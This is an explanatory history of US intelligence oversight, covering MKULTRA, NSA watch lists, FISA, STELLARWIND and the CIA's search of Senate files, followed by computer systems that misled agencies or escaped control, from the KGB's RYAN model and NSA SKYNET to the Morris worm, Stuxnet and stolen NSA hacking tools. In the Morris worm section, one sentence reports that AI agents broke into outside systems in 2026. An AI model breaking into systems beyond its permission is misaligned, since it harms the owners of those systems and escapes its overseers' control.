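The Senate intelligence committee was two years old when it investigated the NSA's part in the Data Encryption Standard in 1978. Before the committee existed, a handful of senior members of Congress had overseen the intelligence agencies informally and asked few questions. Congress set up permanent committees and a special court after investigators found that the CIA had drugged people without their knowledge, and that the NSA and its predecessors had collected Americans' telegrams for 30 years. From October 2001 a new surveillance programme bypassed that court, and most members of the committees did not know about it.

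### MKULTRA and the missing files

From 1953 to 1964, the CIA's MKULTRA project paid for research into controlling human behaviour, much of it with drugs. Admiral Stansfield Turner, the CIA's director, described the surviving records at an August 1977 Senate hearing, published as *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977). He counted 149 subprojects. Eight dealt with hypnosis, and four with magicians' tricks that an agent could use to slip someone a drug. Others covered lie detectors, electroshock and extrasensory perception. Fourteen definitely used human volunteers and 19 more probably did. In six, the subjects did not know they were part of an experiment.

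Some of these people took LSD unknowingly in CIA safe houses in New York and San Francisco. Others were sex offenders confined in a state hospital. Researchers also recruited heroin addicts for LSD experiments and paid them in heroin. In 1953 Frank Olson, a civilian army employee, died in a fall from a New York hotel window about a week after the CIA gave him LSD without telling him. Senator Edward Kennedy said at the hearing that the agents watching the subjects were not qualified scientific observers and seldom saw them after the first few hours. Several subjects fell ill for hours or days.

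The CIA's inspector general examined the project in 1963 without help from Congress or the press, and his report led the agency to stop testing drugs on unwitting Americans. But the report stayed inside the agency, and nobody tried to find the people who had been given the drugs.

In January 1973 the CIA destroyed most of the files. Kennedy said Richard Helms, then the director, had ordered it; Turner said the retiring head of the technical branch had ordered it with Helms's authorisation. The files had never been extensive, because the staff kept no records of how they planned and approved tests, as the inspector general had noted in 1963. When a presidential commission and two Senate committees investigated in 1975, they had the inspector general's report and some payment records, and the former officials they questioned could not recall the details.

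Seven boxes of MKUltra financial papers survived because the CIA's budget section had mistakenly filed them under its own name when it sent them to a records centre in 1970. The agency therefore overlooked them when it destroyed the programme's files in 1973 and again when it searched for files in 1975. A CIA employee found them in March 1977 while answering a freedom-of-information request, and Congress heard about them in July.

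The boxes held the names of 185 outside researchers and, by Turner's count, 80 institutions, 44 of them colleges or universities. (Kennedy said there were 86 institutions.) Most had not known that the money came from the CIA. One private medical institution received $375,000 for a building through an intermediary, and because the money looked like a private gift, other federal funds matched it. The CIA's general counsel had written an opinion that this was legal.

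The investigators could therefore establish who had paid whom, and roughly for what. They could not tell what the experiments had found or, for three subprojects, what the purpose had been. Most importantly, the boxes contained no names of unwitting subjects. Turner could promise only to look for clues to their identities, whereas the committee that investigated radiation experiments in the 1990s could recommend compensation for people it could identify.

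### SHAMROCK and MINARET

In December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on American dissidents, and a month later the Senate set up an investigating committee under Frank Church of Idaho. One of its investigators recalls in the CIA's *Recollections of the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA* that the press had published no exposés of the NSA when he began. The committee therefore had to find the NSA's programmes largely on its own.

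Operation SHAMROCK started in August 1945, when the army asked three telegraph companies to keep supplying foreign governments' messages in peacetime. The companies' lawyers advised that this would be illegal. According to the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, the companies agreed on condition that the attorney general would protect them from lawsuits. Officials repeated the assurances in 1947 and 1949, and the committee found no evidence that the companies ever sought them again. Two of the companies gave access to almost all the international telegrams they carried. In the later years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 messages a month. The agency never told the companies that it was reading Americans' telegrams as well as those of foreign targets.

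The Church Committee called SHAMROCK the largest government interception programme affecting Americans. The CIA's mail-opening programme was much smaller, but its officers opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973, according to the committee's figures in Alpha History's *Church Committee Domestic Intelligence 1976*.

From 1969, MINARET was the NSA's code name for using lists of names to select messages from the traffic it was already collecting. Agencies had begun submitting Americans' names in the early 1960s, to follow dealings with Cuba and to protect the president. In October 1967 the army asked the NSA whether foreign governments were influencing "peace" and "Black Power" groups. A senior NSA official testified that he had never seen such a request before.

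Over the next six years the civil disturbance list included about 1,200 American names. The FBI supplied about 950 of them and the Secret Service about 180. The NSA sent other agencies about 2,000 reports, about a tenth of which came from messages between two Americans. The committee found no significant foreign support for the protesters.

A separate list named 450 Americans whom the drug enforcement bureau suspected of trafficking. The bureau had wanted to listen to calls from some public telephones in New York but concluded that it could not legally tap them. The NSA monitored the international circuits instead, and so picked up calls from all over the country.

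The NSA hid MINARET more carefully than its most sensitive foreign work. Reports about Americans carried no serial number and no mention of the NSA, and the agency asked some recipients to return or destroy them within two weeks. Most of the messages were personal and harmless. The committee concluded that the NSA kept the reports so secret because they involved American citizens. General Lew Allen, who became the NSA's director in 1973, said the strict controls had significantly reduced the reports' intelligence value.

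The watch lists ended before any journalist had written about them. In 1973 Henry Petersen, a senior Justice Department lawyer, asked the intelligence agencies whether they had electronic surveillance bearing on a criminal prosecution, and so learned of a programme his department had not known about. The government dropped one case after the NSA reported that it had intercepted messages. Allen, who already had doubts, suspended the reports, and in October the attorney general told him the lists were of "questionable legality".

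### The committees and the court

The NSA had no charter from Congress; President Truman had created it in 1952 by a top secret directive. Its general counsel told the Church Committee that no existing statute limited its signals intelligence. He also believed that the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches did not apply when the agency intercepted Americans' international messages for foreign intelligence.

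In February 1976 President Ford issued an order prohibiting intelligence agencies from testing drugs on people without their written, witnessed consent. The Senate established a permanent intelligence committee that May, and the House followed in 1977. The hope was that legislators entitled to regular information would not have to wait for a scandal before asking questions.

Congress went further in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. To wiretap someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes, the government now had to show a judge on a secret court probable cause to think the target was a foreign power or its agent. This was the only lawful route apart from ordinary criminal warrants. Even after a formal declaration of war, the act allowed only 15 days of surveillance without a warrant. But it did not cover most of what the NSA collected abroad, and Congress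 never wrote the full charter that the Church Committee had discussed.

For two decades the court approved nearly every application. Critics said this proved the judges were a rubber stamp. Government lawyers answered that they prepared applications carefully because they knew a judge would read them. That explanation is plausible, but outsiders could not check it.

### STELLARWIND: who was allowed to know

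On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the 11 September attacks, President Bush authorised the NSA to intercept communications into and out of the United States without court orders when one party seemed to belong to al-Qaeda or a related group. The agency also collected telephone and internet metadata in bulk, meaning records of who contacted whom but not of what they said. The NSA's cover name for the programme was STELLARWIND, according to the classified inspectors general's report (2009), which the government released with deletions in 2015 after the *New York Times* sued.

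Congress had ordered that report in 2008. In the public version, *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), the inspectors general of the CIA, the NSA, the Justice and Defense Departments and the office of the director of national intelligence described who had been given access to the programme. Bush personally decided every request to give access to someone who was not running it. Until May 2003 he approved only three people at the Justice Department outside the FBI: Attorney General John Ashcroft, the department's intelligence counsel and the lawyer John Yoo. Ashcroft asked to add his deputy and his chief of staff, and the White House refused.

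More than 500 people knew about the programme by June 2002, according to a leaked draft history by the NSA's inspector general, quoted by the civil liberties group EFF. Emptywheel's *Working Thread NSA IG Report* (2013), a blogger's notes on the document, reports that the same draft gives 3,000 by January 2007. The White House freely admitted people who were needed to work on the programme, but kept out most of those whose job was to question it.

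From January 2002, the
presiding judge was the only member of the surveillance court who knew about the programme. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who took over that May, was allowed to read a short legal memorandum but not to keep it for study, according to the leaked draft by the NSA Inspector General. Neither the NSA nor the Justice Department put the programme before the court as a case, so the judges never ruled on whether it was legal.

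The White House first briefed the chair and senior minority member of each congressional intelligence committee about the programme on 25 October 2001. The NSA held 17 briefings for members and staff before the press revealed part of the programme in December 2005. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, told the inspectors general that nobody at any of the briefings had suggested stopping it. But legislators had little chance to form an independent view. After a briefing in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller sent Vice-President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter and kept a copy in a sealed envelope. He wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult anyone who was.

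### An opinion that nobody checked

Yoo worked in the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the rest of the executive branch. Its lawyers normally review each other's drafts rigorously, but Yoo's supervisor, Jay Bybee, was never cleared for the programme and learned from the news that his deputy had written its legal justification. Yoo signed his first opinion on the programme on 2 November 2001, four weeks after the programme began. Ashcroft had already certified the programme as legal on the day he first heard of it.

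Yoo argued that Congress could not limit the president's power to conduct searches for national security, and that FISA should therefore be read as not restricting that power. He did not mention FISA's provision for 15 days of surveillance after a declaration of war, which suggests that Congress meant the act to apply in wartime. He also left out the Supreme Court's 1952 decision against President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War, a leading case on what a president may do against the wishes of Congress. A colleague checking his draft would probably have noticed both omissions. The opinions also did not accurately describe some of the NSA's activities, but this was harder to spot because a reviewer would have needed to know what the NSA was doing.

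The NSA's lawyers could not review his reasoning. When the agency's general counsel asked to read the opinion, the vice-president's counsel, David Addington, read him a few paragraphs over a secure phone, according to emptywheel. In December 2003 Addington turned down a request from the NSA's inspector general and deputy general counsel.

The second check was on the facts. Bush renewed the programme about every 45 days on the basis of a memorandum on the terrorist threat. At first, the CIA analysts who wrote it did not know what it was for. The director's chief of staff then added a paragraph, originally supplied by the White House, that said terrorists could and would attack again and recommended surveillance. If CIA lawyers thought the case for renewal was not compelling, they asked the analysts for more threat information. Staff called the later versions "scary memos". The danger from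 al-Qaeda was real, and the analysts had plenty of evidence for it. But no CIA director ever declined to sign a memorandum, and the routine made it hard for anyone to conclude that the emergency had passed.

### March 2004

Jack Goldsmith replaced Bybee in October 2003 and, unlike Bybee, gained access to the programme. He and Patrick Philbin, who had taken over Yoo's advisory role, concluded that parts of it had no legal basis. James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, agreed after the White House gave him access. Ashcroft also agreed on 4 March 2004. Hours later he went into hospital with severe pancreatitis, leaving Comey in charge of the department.

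Bush's authorisation expired on 11 March. On 9 March Cheney told Comey that refusing to renew it would put thousands of lives at risk. On 10 March officials briefed the Gang of Eight in the White House without inviting anyone from the Justice Department. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, later said the congressional leaders had agreed the programme should continue, but three of them disputed his account.

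That evening Gonzales and the president's chief of staff, Andrew Card, took the renewal to Ashcroft's bed in intensive care. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin got there first. According to Comey, Ashcroft restated the legal objections and said that Comey, not he, was the attorney general. Bush renewed the programme the next morning, with Gonzales signing in place of the attorney general.

Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign. On 12 March Comey and Mueller each spoke to Bush in person. Comey thought from Bush's reaction that the president's staff had not fully told him about the objections. Five days later Bush agreed to drop the activities that the Justice Department could not support.

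The NSA Inspector General's leaked draft identifies the bulk collection of internet metadata as the main one. NSA lawyers had thought it lawful because the agency did not "acquire" a message until an analyst selected it. The NSA stopped collecting on 26 March. The Justice Department then looked for a way to restart through the surveillance court, and on 14 July Kollar-Kotelly's court granted an order that gave the NSA essentially the same authority. The order limited which data links the agency could use and how many people could see the results.

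A few lawyers had risked their careers to force President Bush to stop illegal collection, but the public didn't learn about it for years. The collection resumed in under four months with a judge's approval, which FISA had required from the start. In 2008 Congress gave the government broader power to intercept international communications than Bush had claimed for the part of the programme he had acknowledged.

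### What the secrecy cost

The five inspectors general found that STELLARWIND had generally played a limited role in the FBI's work against terrorism. The CIA had no procedure for judging the programme's usefulness. Most of the CIA personnel given access early on were senior managers, and too few working analysts could use the reports. The NSA also disguised the source so well that readers often did not know they were using STELLARWIND information. Roll Call's *Declassified Report Questions Value of Warrantless Wiretaps* (2015) summarises the fuller version of the inspectors general's report in similar terms. Hayden disagreed, saying the programme would almost certainly have located two of the September 2001 hijackers had it existed earlier.

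Secrecy also prevented STELLARWIND from being discovered the way Petersen had discovered the watch lists in 1973. No lawyer responsible for terrorism prosecutions knew about the programme until mid-2004, so prosecutors could not tell whether it had produced evidence that the law required them to give to defendants. The inspectors general recommended that the department consider re-examining old cases.

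The inspectors general interviewed about 200 people, but Ashcroft, Addington, Card and Yoo declined or did not respond, so the inspectors never learned why Yoo had worked alone. Several of the legal opinions were still secret in July 2009, and the National Security Archive, a research group, was suing for them, according to its *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009).

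### The telephone records and the Privacy Board

The NSA began collecting telephone records under a court order in May 2006, after a company that had been supplying them read about the wiretapping in the newspaper and asked the government to compel it to hand them over. More than a dozen judges renewed the order, but none wrote an opinion explaining its statutory basis until August 2013. By then Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had given one of the orders to journalists.

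The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported on the programme in January 2014, after reading the classified files. It examined 12 cases that the government offered as successes and found that the telephone records had made no concrete difference to the outcome of any case involving a threat to the United States. The programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. The board concluded, by three votes to two, that the programme lacked a valid legal basis and should end.

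Intelligence officials had earlier said that NSA surveillance had helped to stop 54 plots and other terrorist activities, but most of those cases relied on a different programme aimed at foreigners abroad. They argued more convincingly that foiled plots were the wrong measure of the telephone records programme, because the records could quickly show that a foreign conspiracy had no American members. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called this "peace of mind". The board accepted that this had some value, but not enough to justify keeping records on nearly everyone when investigators could request the records for particular numbers. The White House and the two dissenting members disagreed with the majority on the law. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

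### The CIA searches the Senate's computers

In 2005 a senior CIA official had 92 videotapes of interrogations destroyed. The *New York Times* revealed this in 2007, and the Senate intelligence committee began an inquiry that grew into a study of the agency's whole detention and interrogation programme. Committee staff read more than six million pages in a building the CIA had leased, on computers the CIA maintained. The agency had agreed to stay out of the part of the network reserved for the committee's own work.

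The documents included an internal CIA review. The committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, said it supported the staff's criticisms and contradicted the agency's official reply. CIA officials, suspecting that the staff had obtained the review improperly, searched the committee's part of the network. When Feinstein publicly accused them in March 2014, the CIA's director, John Brennan, said that hacking the Senate was "beyond the scope of reason".

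In July the CIA's inspector general, David Buckley, found that five employees, two lawyers and three computer specialists, had improperly accessed the committee's files. The three specialists showed a "lack of candor" when his investigators questioned them. After Brennan ordered a halt, security officers still searched by keyword and read some of the Senate staff's emails. The CIA had also asked the Justice Department to consider prosecuting the staff, and Buckley found that the request was based on inaccurate information.

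Brennan apologised to Feinstein. A review board he appointed then recommended no punishment, saying the two sides had never clearly agreed on the rules for the network. The committee published a summary of its study that December, but the full text stayed classified.

### Does oversight work without leaks?

Defenders of the system can point out that officials stopped the drug tests in 1963, the watch lists in 1973 and the internet collection in 2004, all before the press knew about them. The CIA's own inspector general established what had happened to the Senate's computers. The public has also learned of programmes sooner. SHAMROCK ran for 30 years before the public heard of it, and STELLARWIND ran for just over four before the *New York Times* reported part of it.

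Sceptics answer that the law hardly changed until someone outside government knew about the programmes. The Church Committee was set up after newspaper reports, and the NSA did not brief the surveillance court's other judges on STELLARWIND until January 2006, weeks after the *Times* reported on it. The Privacy Board studied telephone records because of Snowden's disclosures. A citizen's request brought the surviving MKULTRA files to light after two Senate committees had failed to get them.

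The sceptics have the stronger argument on public accountability, but 1973 and 2004 show that insiders can stop an illegal programme if someone independent gets to see it. Insiders working in secret rarely asked whether the programme was useful. Known cases may also make oversight look better or worse than it was, since a programme that overseers quietly stopped and one they never discovered would look the same from outside.

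People who report problems through official channels have had mixed protection. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, helped the Defense Department's inspector general investigate waste in a large NSA data project. The inspector general's report of December 2004 supported many of his complaints, according to POGO's *Inspector General's Report Backs NSA Whistleblower's Allegations of Waste*, but it stayed secret for years. In 2010 the Justice Department charged Drake under the Espionage Act, then dropped those charges the next year in return for a guilty plea to a misdemeanour. Legislators and their staff can also come under suspicion. In leak inquiries that began in 2017, investigators obtained records of two members of Congress and 43 congressional employees, CBS News reported.

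## Computer systems that misled agencies, spread or were stolen, 1981 to 2017

From the 1980s, secret agencies used software for judgements that officers had once made themselves, and they later stockpiled hacking programs. Some of this software misled the people who relied on it. Other programs spread beyond the computers they were meant for, and in 2017 attackers used a stolen NSA program against hospitals and shipping companies.

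### RYAN, the KGB's warning system

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told his officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and might launch a nuclear attack without warning. The KGB made early detection of such an attack its first priority and pressed the East German and Czechoslovak services to help. It called the effort RYAN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack.

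The fullest American account is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top secret study. The National Security Archive (2015) published it after trying for 12 years to get it released. According to the board, the KGB had been using a computer model since 1979 to compare the strength of the two superpowers. The model held 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new figures, and the state planning committee supplied secret data on the Soviet economy.

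The program gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and rated the Soviet Union against it. The experts who ran it thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 but preferred 70. By 1984 the score was 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The report also cites a source, deleted by censors, for the claim that the Soviet Union would then attack first within a few weeks.

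KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it became strong enough, so they treated a measure of relative power as a measure of danger. The computer could not test this assumption, which was the system's weak point. The score could have fallen because the Soviet economy was doing badly, even if American intentions had not changed. The board thought the numbers might have impressed the Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. It could not tell how much the model influenced them, and found no sign that they had tied any military plan to its results.

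The KGB also asked its officers abroad to look for practical signs of war. Officers in London had to watch banks, slaughterhouses and post offices. In March 1984 headquarters praised them for an especially interesting report on a local campaign for blood donors. The same month the officers sent a top-priority cable about a cruise missile exercise they had read about in a British newspaper. By then most of them doubted the programme, but they sent what headquarters wanted. Their reports usually lacked context or named sources, so they seemed to confirm the fears that had led Moscow to ask for them.

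From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which its commanders practised releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Two American intelligence estimates in 1984 dismissed the Soviet alarm as propaganda, but the board later concluded that some Soviet forces had been preparing to answer or forestall a real attack.

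The board wanted analysts to set out each serious explanation, along with how likely it was to be true and how much harm would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. In 1984, propaganda might reasonably have looked like the most likely explanation, but genuine fear would still have deserved attention because ignoring it could have led to a nuclear war.

Historians who have used Eastern European archives doubt that RYAN caused any crisis. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) describes it as little more than a research project at the time of Able Archer. Some KGB posts received their first list of warning signs only in February 1983. In July 1981 Andropov had told the head of the Stasi, the East German security service, that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* (Colom Piella, 2024) argues that RYAN did not start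 operating until 1984 and may never have worked fully. It also questions the evidence of Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain and first linked RYAN to the exercise. The need-to-know rule would have kept Gordievsky from seeing what Soviet military intelligence was collecting.

The best document on this side is *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984), by the Stasi's foreign intelligence chief. It records a visit that August by a KGB general, Shapkin. The KGB had set up a division for RYAN only the month before. It had set aside 300 posts but was still deciding how to organise the division and planning the technology.

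The National Security Archive (2018) rejects the idea that the war scare was imaginary, citing a March 1981 speech in which Andropov called the international situation the most acute since the Second World War. But Andropov could have feared war without having a working computer system to warn him of it. The archives make it unlikely that RYAN set off the alerts of November 1983, and the board's own examples of bad reporting from London come from spring 1984. Colom Piella accepts that the alerts still need an explanation.

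Shapkin himself told the East Germans not to be misled by the large number of Western military measures, and said the list of warning signs should include only measures that a surprise attack would require.

### SKYNET and the arithmetic of rare targets

The NSA had a similar problem when it tried to find al-Qaeda's couriers among Pakistan's mobile phones. The NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a presentation from June of that year, describes an attempt to use a computer to find phones used in a similar way to those of a handful of known couriers. The program searched records of where and when people used their phones, but not the contents of their calls. It covered about 55 million "selectors", or identifiers such as phone numbers. Because one person can have several phones, news reports were often wrong to describe these as 55 million people.

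SKYNET used a random forest, which builds many decision trees, each from a random part of its training data, and averages their predictions, as Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* explains. The NSA trained it on 100,000 ordinary records and very few known couriers. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reports that the agency tested the program by showing it six of seven known cases and checking whether it could find the seventh, using 80 facts about each phone.

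A second set of slides, also titled NSA's *SKYNET*, gives the results. If the agency accepted that it would miss half the couriers, the program wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the other selectors. More training data reduced this to 0.008 per cent. Both rates sound tiny, but the program applied them to a very large number:

55,000,000 × 0.0018 = 99,000 false alarms

55,000,000 × 0.00008 = 4,400 false alarms

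The slides do not say how many couriers there were. If C selectors really belonged to couriers and the program found half of them, the share of flagged selectors that were correct would be

0.5C ÷ (0.5C + false alarms)

With 1,000 couriers' phones in the country, the program would find 500. At the higher error rate, only one flagged phone in 200 would belong to a courier, and at the lower rate about one in ten would. With 100 couriers' phones, only about one flagged phone in 90 would belong to a courier, even at the lower error rate. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When the target is rare enough, most alarms are false even if the test is seldom wrong.

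The program ranked the phones it flagged, so the agency did not have to treat them all alike. Among the top 100, it did 46 times better than chance at finding selectors that the NSA was already monitoring. That result is useful if analysts investigate each name on a short list. It is weaker evidence that the people on the list were couriers, since the agency might have been wrong about some of those it was monitoring. The error rates were also uncertain, because seven known cases are too few to estimate reliably how many couriers a program will miss.

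In 2016 the technology site Ars Technica suggested that SKYNET might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people in drone strikes. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* summarises the charge. Patrick Ball, a statistician who studies human rights abuses, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of how it had trained the program. He was more cautious in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, where he said that random forests were a good method.

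No public document shows that anyone ordered a strike because of a SKYNET score. American drone strikes in Pakistan peaked in 2010, and the slides still described the findings as preliminary in 2012, so the larger claim is probably wrong. But nobody outside the government can say what the NSA did with the list, which matters more because the system might have influenced decisions to kill.

The Intercept (2015) reported that one of the slides labelled Ahmad Zaidan, who ran Al Jazeera's Islamabad office, as a member of al-Qaeda, with his photograph and a terrorist watch-list number. Zaidan denied being a member. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other al-Qaeda leaders, so his travel and contacts might well have resembled a courier's. A human analyst could see this innocent explanation, and the slide gave his employer.

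Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist working in Syria, later sued because they believed they were on a list of people to kill. The court dismissed Zaidan's claim. In Kareem's case, the government argued that answering his claim would reveal military secrets, and the judge agreed and ended the case, according to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*. So neither man could find out whether the government had targeted him, or what part a computer had played.

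### The Morris worm and Stuxnet

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, on the early internet. His father was chief scientist at the NSA's National Computer Security Center. Morris said he had wanted to show how vulnerable the network was, but he misjudged how quickly the worm would multiply. Infected machines ran so many copies that they slowed down or stopped.

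Purdue cyberTAP's *Do you know what the Morris worm is?* (2024) gives the usual figure of about 6,000 computers infected out of 60,000. Paul Graham, a programmer and friend of Morris, later recalled that the figure came from someone guessing the size of the network and then guessing that the worm had reached a tenth of it. *The internet worm* gives a more cautious estimate of several thousand machines. The worm disrupted service for days but damaged no files.

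Morris could not stop the worm after releasing it. Overnight a friend posted an anonymous message explaining how to block it, but the network was so disrupted that few people saw it in time. Many managers disconnected their computers to protect them, which also cut them off from the warnings and fixes others were sending.

Volunteers at several universities did most of the work of analysing and stopping the worm. Programmers at Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed its code to find out what it did, and Berkeley published fixes for the flaws the worm used. By the evening of 3 November, Purdue University had found and published a simple way to stop it from infecting a machine. No one was in charge, and the volunteers did not know at first whether the worm would destroy data.

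On 8 November the National Computer Security Center held a hurried meeting in Baltimore to discuss the worm. It also asked Purdue to remove its partly reconstructed version of the code from a file that others could read, because it feared someone would turn the code into a more dangerous program. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue, said the university had complied to be cooperative, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Purdue Agrees to Withhold Details of ‘Virus’ Program*. He shared the worry but thought controlling the code was "a losing battle", because hundreds of copies were already circulating.

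Spafford also saw reasons to publish the code. The people who ran the infected computers wanted to read it to be sure that it had done no lasting damage and that they had closed every hole. Withholding it might have delayed a copycat, but it would also have left those people relying on someone else's assurance. The NSA's centre could ask a university to keep quiet but had no power to make it do so.

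Later that month the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, funded a permanent Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. CERT gave people one place to report attacks and get advice. Companies and foreign researchers could deal with a university team more easily than with an intelligence agency. In 1990 a court sentenced Morris to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems, which again raised the question of who must help when a program reaches other people's machines.

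In June 2010 a Belarusian security company found Stuxnet, a far more carefully designed program that sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it, though neither has officially admitted this. By late September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 40 per cent of them outside Iran. The worm did little harm to most of them because it was designed to act only on equipment like that at Natanz. It also had a date on which to stop spreading. These limits prevented a wider disaster, but they did not keep the worm secret, and anyone with an infected computer could study how it worked.

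### Stolen hacking tools

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools it had taken from the NSA. On 14 April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The *Washington Post* later reported that the NSA had used the tool for more than five years. The agency warned Microsoft once it suspected the theft, and Microsoft issued a patch a month before the tool's release. Many organisations had not installed the patch when attacks using EternalBlue began.

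On 12 May 2017 attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files and displayed a ransom demand. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 81 of the 236 health service trusts, and the government put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage run from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, stopped most of the spread that afternoon by registering a web domain he had found in the code, without knowing what effect this would have. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

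NotPetya followed on 27 June. It began in Ukraine, in an update to widely used accounting software, and soon reached companies around the world. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and the White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. The United States and Britain said Russia's military was responsible. EternalBlue was only one of several ways NotPetya spread, and NotPetya could infect some computers that had Microsoft's fix installed. The NSA's decision to keep the flaw secret was therefore not responsible for all of the damage.

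No one has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers obtained the tools. Investigators found that Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, had taken home a huge amount of classified material over about 20 years. He was sentenced to nine years in prison, but prosecutors never charged him with giving any of it to the Shadow Brokers. In 2019 Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using versions of some NSA tools since March 2016, months before the first leak. Symantec thought the Chinese group might have copied the tools after seeing them used in an attack, rather than stolen them.

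A CIA employee also stole material on the agency's hacking tools in the spring of 2016. WikiLeaks began publishing descriptions of the tools in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. An internal CIA task force reported on the theft that October, and Senator Ron Wyden released part of its report in 2020. The task force could say only that the employee took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, because the system kept no adequate record of what people did on it.

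The task force blamed the agency's hacking unit for neglecting the security of its own network while it built weapons. Daily security practices had become "woefully lax". Staff shared system administrators' passwords, the unit had no effective controls on portable storage devices, and users could reach old data indefinitely. A single copy of the unit's tools could do great damage, yet it had not put most of its sensitive cyber weapons into separate compartments. It therefore lacked much of the separation that General Groves had imposed on the Manhattan Project.

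The CIA learned of the theft about a year after it happened, and only because WikiLeaks published the material. The task force said that if a foreign state had taken the data and kept quiet, the agency might still not have known. In 1945, the laboratory that employed Klaus Fuchs likewise did not know that its secrets had been stolen. AI companies face a similar risk that the theft of model weights will go unnoticed. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the Vault 7 theft, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for this and other crimes.

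Wyden noted that Congress had exempted the intelligence agencies from the basic security rules that the Department of Homeland Security could set for other federal departments, because it assumed that agencies responsible for secrets would protect them well. Nobody outside had been checking whether the CIA's hacking unit was protecting its secrets.

### How the government decides whether to disclose a flaw

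When an agency discovers a software flaw that the manufacturer doesn't know about, it can report the flaw so that the manufacturer fixes it, or keep it secret for use in spying and attacks. The American government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, named for the interests, or "equities", that different agencies have in the outcome. The process dates from 2010, but the public knew little about it until lawsuits and leaks forced officials to explain it. In November 2017, after the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, the White House published a charter that set out the steps.

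1. An agency that finds a flaw checks that it is new and not publicly known. It then sends a description to a secretariat, with a recommendation to disclose or withhold it. The NSA runs the secretariat.
2. Within one business day the secretariat tells the other members of a review board. Ten departments and agencies sit on it, including the Commerce, Treasury and Energy departments as well as the CIA and the Defense Department.
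3. Members with an interest have five business days to accept the recommendation or object. If someone objects, specialists from the agencies try to settle the matter within another seven.
4. The board decides any remaining dispute. It tries to reach agreement and, failing that, takes a majority vote. An agency that loses can appeal to more senior officials through the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the agency normally tells the manufacturer within seven business days. If the decision is to withhold, the board must look at the flaw again every year.

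The board has to consider how many people use the product, how badly an attacker could hurt them, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these against the value of the intelligence and whether the agency could get it another way. It can also choose a middle course, such as limiting how an agency uses the flaw or advising people how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.

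The charter improved on an entirely secret procedure, but it left large gaps. Agreements with foreign governments or private suppliers can keep a flaw out of the process. In 2016 the FBI paid a company to unlock the iPhone of a man who had carried out a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The bureau had not bought the technical details, so it said it had nothing to submit. The NSA also runs the secretariat, although it has an obvious interest in the result.

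Outsiders have few figures for judging the process. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but did not say how long it had used them first. Congress later required a yearly report to the intelligence committees with an unclassified part. The report for 2023 said the government had disclosed 39 flaws that year, ten of which it had earlier decided to withhold. It did not say how many remained secret.

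The argument for keeping flaws secret depends partly on whether other people are likely to find them. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied more than 200 previously secret flaws and the programs written to exploit them. On average, a flaw became public 6.9 years after it was first discovered. A quarter became public in less than a year and a half, while another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and published about 5.7 per cent of the flaws.

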